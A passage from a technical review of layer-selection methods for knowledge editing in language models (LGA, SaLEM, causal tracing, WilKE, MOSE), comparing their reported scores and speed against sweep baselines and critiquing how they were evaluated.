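*Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers* (Mishra, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) introduced SaLEM, the main gradient-based alternative to LGA. SaLEM chooses layers with saliency maps, which use gradients to measure how strongly each layer affects the output. Mishra and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing layers by hand or repeating causal tracing for every new architecture. They report the same accuracy as earlier approaches with a third of the edits. According to Datta and colleagues, SaLEM uses only the gradient for the new answer.

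Datta and colleagues compared the selection methods in GPT-2 XL, using r-ROME, ROME and EMMET on four datasets. LGA's overall score was on average 1.94% higher than causal tracing's and 29.40% higher than SaLEM's. These are relative gains, so 1.94% is a little over one point. Causal tracing's layer scored higher than LGA's in one of the twelve comparisons, EMMET on WikiBio.

On zsRE, the layers LGA picked had an overall score 8.69% higher than layers picked at random, on average across the three models. The baseline used only three random layers per model. In LLaMA2-7B, those random layers averaged 95.76 for edit success, close to the 96.25 for LGA's choice.

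A small sweep is a more demanding baseline to compare against. The table gives overall scores with r-ROME on two datasets. The small sweep used the same samples as the other methods.

| Model and dataset | Best layer in hindsight | Small sweep | LGA | Causal tracing | SaLEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 81.33 | 80.83 | 73.26 | 71.71 | 49.37 |
| LLaMA2-7B, WikiBio | 87.71 | 87.71 | 81.72 | 79.60 | 78.17 |
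| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 77.93 | 77.80 | 75.97 | 66.82 | 76.28 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiRecent | 71.39 | 71.08 | 70.00 | 69.67 | 70.70 |
| LLaMA2-7B, WikiRecent | 76.40 | 76.25 | 74.45 | 74.56 | 74.31 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiRecent | 65.29 | 64.74 | 64.74 | 64.36 | 63.03 |

The small sweep matched or beat LGA every time, by up to 7.6 points. It had an advantage because it chose the layer by the same overall score used in the comparison, and on WikiBio weak edits get higher overall scores than they should. But when Datta and colleagues chose the layer by edit success instead, the sweep also gave higher edit success than LGA in all six cases.

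On WikiRecent, LGA scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than SaLEM in GPT-2 XL with all three editors. It also scored slightly lower than causal tracing in LLaMA2-7B, which contradicts the paper's statement that LGA beat tracing throughout.

The results after ten edits in a row are mixed. Datta and colleagues report average gains for LGA of 7.9% over tracing and 511% over SaLEM, but a few extreme ratios dominate the SaLEM average. Edits at SaLEM's layer in GPT-2 XL almost completely failed on some datasets. On WikiCounterfact, for example, SaLEM's overall score was 1.16 and LGA's was 65.01. On WikiBio, SaLEM did best in LLaMA2-7B, and tracing did slightly better than LGA in GPT-2 XL. In Gemma3-12B on zsRE, edit success was 48.94 at LGA's layer and 65.00 at the traced layer. Each score comes from only ten facts, so one failed edit can lower edit success by ten points.

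LGA also did well on longer texts in two of the three models. In Gemma3-12B, it had the lowest overall score of the three methods on UnKE, a dataset of unstructured text, with 36.44 against 38.39 for tracing and 47.20 for SaLEM. Datta and colleagues halved the constant in the outlier filter for these tests, so users may also have to choose this constant for a new task.

The clearest advantage is speed. With GPT-2 XL and r-ROME, LGA was roughly 30 to over 60 times faster than a full sweep of the sample. If a sweep takes two hours and 40 minutes, LGA would take about three to five minutes. SaLEM was similarly fast, but causal tracing was sometimes no faster than the sweep.

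A user who keeps the same model and type of edit needs to choose a layer only once, so saving a few hours may not justify a worse choice. The time saved matters more when the model is large or when the user repeatedly compares many models. A user could also shortlist layers by their LGA scores and sweep only those, although Datta and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Choosing a layer for each edit

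WilKE, an editor that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses the layer separately for each fact to limit damage over a long series of edits. When the group made 1,024 ROME edits at the default layer of GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, the norm of the edited matrix grew to hundreds of times its original size. Part of this growth came from facts that make the norm jump even when edited alone, and the rest built up gradually.

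Hu and colleagues believe that both problems arise when the subject's pattern does not match the default layer. Their first idea was to pick the layer whose MLP has the strongest activation for the fact, that is, the longest key. This was not enough, because the search for the new output also differs between layers. WilKE therefore picks the layer where the pattern matches best. Over 1,024 edits, they report average improvements of 46.2% in GPT-2 XL and 67.8% in GPT-J over the leading editors of the time.

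Better matching may not explain all of that gain, because choosing different layers also spreads the edits over several matrices, so fewer updates accumulate in each. Assigning every fact to a random layer from a suitable range would help separate the two effects. Removing the facts that caused sudden jumps slowed the growth at the default layer but did not stop it, so choosing better layers for only those facts would not solve the problem.

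In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed a similar selection rule for an editor called MOSE. MOSE multiplies the down-projection by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update to it. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the norm of the edited matrix stays the same after any number of edits.

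MOSE first looks for the layer with the strongest activation, then also takes into account how much the layer's output would have to change. For one fact, with key $k^l$ and required output $v^l$ at layer $l$, the final rule amounts to

$$l^* = \arg\min_l \frac{\|v^l - W^l k^l\|}{\|W^l\|\,\|k^l\|}$$

The printed formula divides by the key vector itself, which most naturally means dividing by its length. Suppose two layers have matrices of norm 2. The first layer's output has to change by a length of 6 and its key has length 3, so its score is 6 / (3 × 2) = 1. The second layer's output has to change by a length of 4 and its key has length 1, so its score is 4 / (1 × 2) = 2. The rule picks the first layer, which has the longer key, even though its output has to change more.

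If $C$ is the identity matrix, a ROME update has size $\|v - Wk\| / \|k\|$, and the MOSE score is that size relative to $W$. MOSE therefore selects the layer where a ROME-style edit would be relatively small. But the score leaves out $C$ and the keys of other subjects, so it does not measure which other facts the edit would disturb.

Scoring every layer would be slow because each one needs its own search for $v^l$. Xu and colleagues report 18.60 seconds per edit for MOSE, against 12.09 for ROME and 16.16 for MEMIT, and attribute the extra time mainly to a matrix decomposition. These times are probably too short to include dozens of additional searches, so the method may consider only a few candidate layers.

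MOSE edits the layer it selects and the two adjacent layers. Xu and colleagues wrote CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in a series of batches and compared three choices of which layers to edit. Editing ROME's default layer did worst, editing only the selected layer did better, and editing the selected layer with its neighbours did best. They did not test the default layer with its neighbours, so the experiment cannot show how much selection still matters when the edit covers three layers. MOSE's average improvement of 12.08% over earlier editors is for the whole method, so it is weak evidence of how much layer selection helps.

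*Interpretability-based Tailored Knowledge Editing in Transformers* (2024) takes a similar approach. To reduce over-editing, its editor, TailoredKE, adapts the depth of each edit to how information about that fact flows through the model. In multimodal models, choosing layers for each input had no clear overall advantage over using the traced layers.

A default layer is a weak baseline for methods that choose a layer for each edit. In Llama-3-8B, layers earlier than the usual ones do better in sweeps, so a selection rule could beat the default merely by moving most edits to a better region. The best fixed layer from a sweep is a fairer baseline. On most of the datasets that Datta and colleagues tested, choosing per edit could improve edit success only slightly over such a layer, so the case for it depends mainly on whether it reduces damage over a long series of edits.
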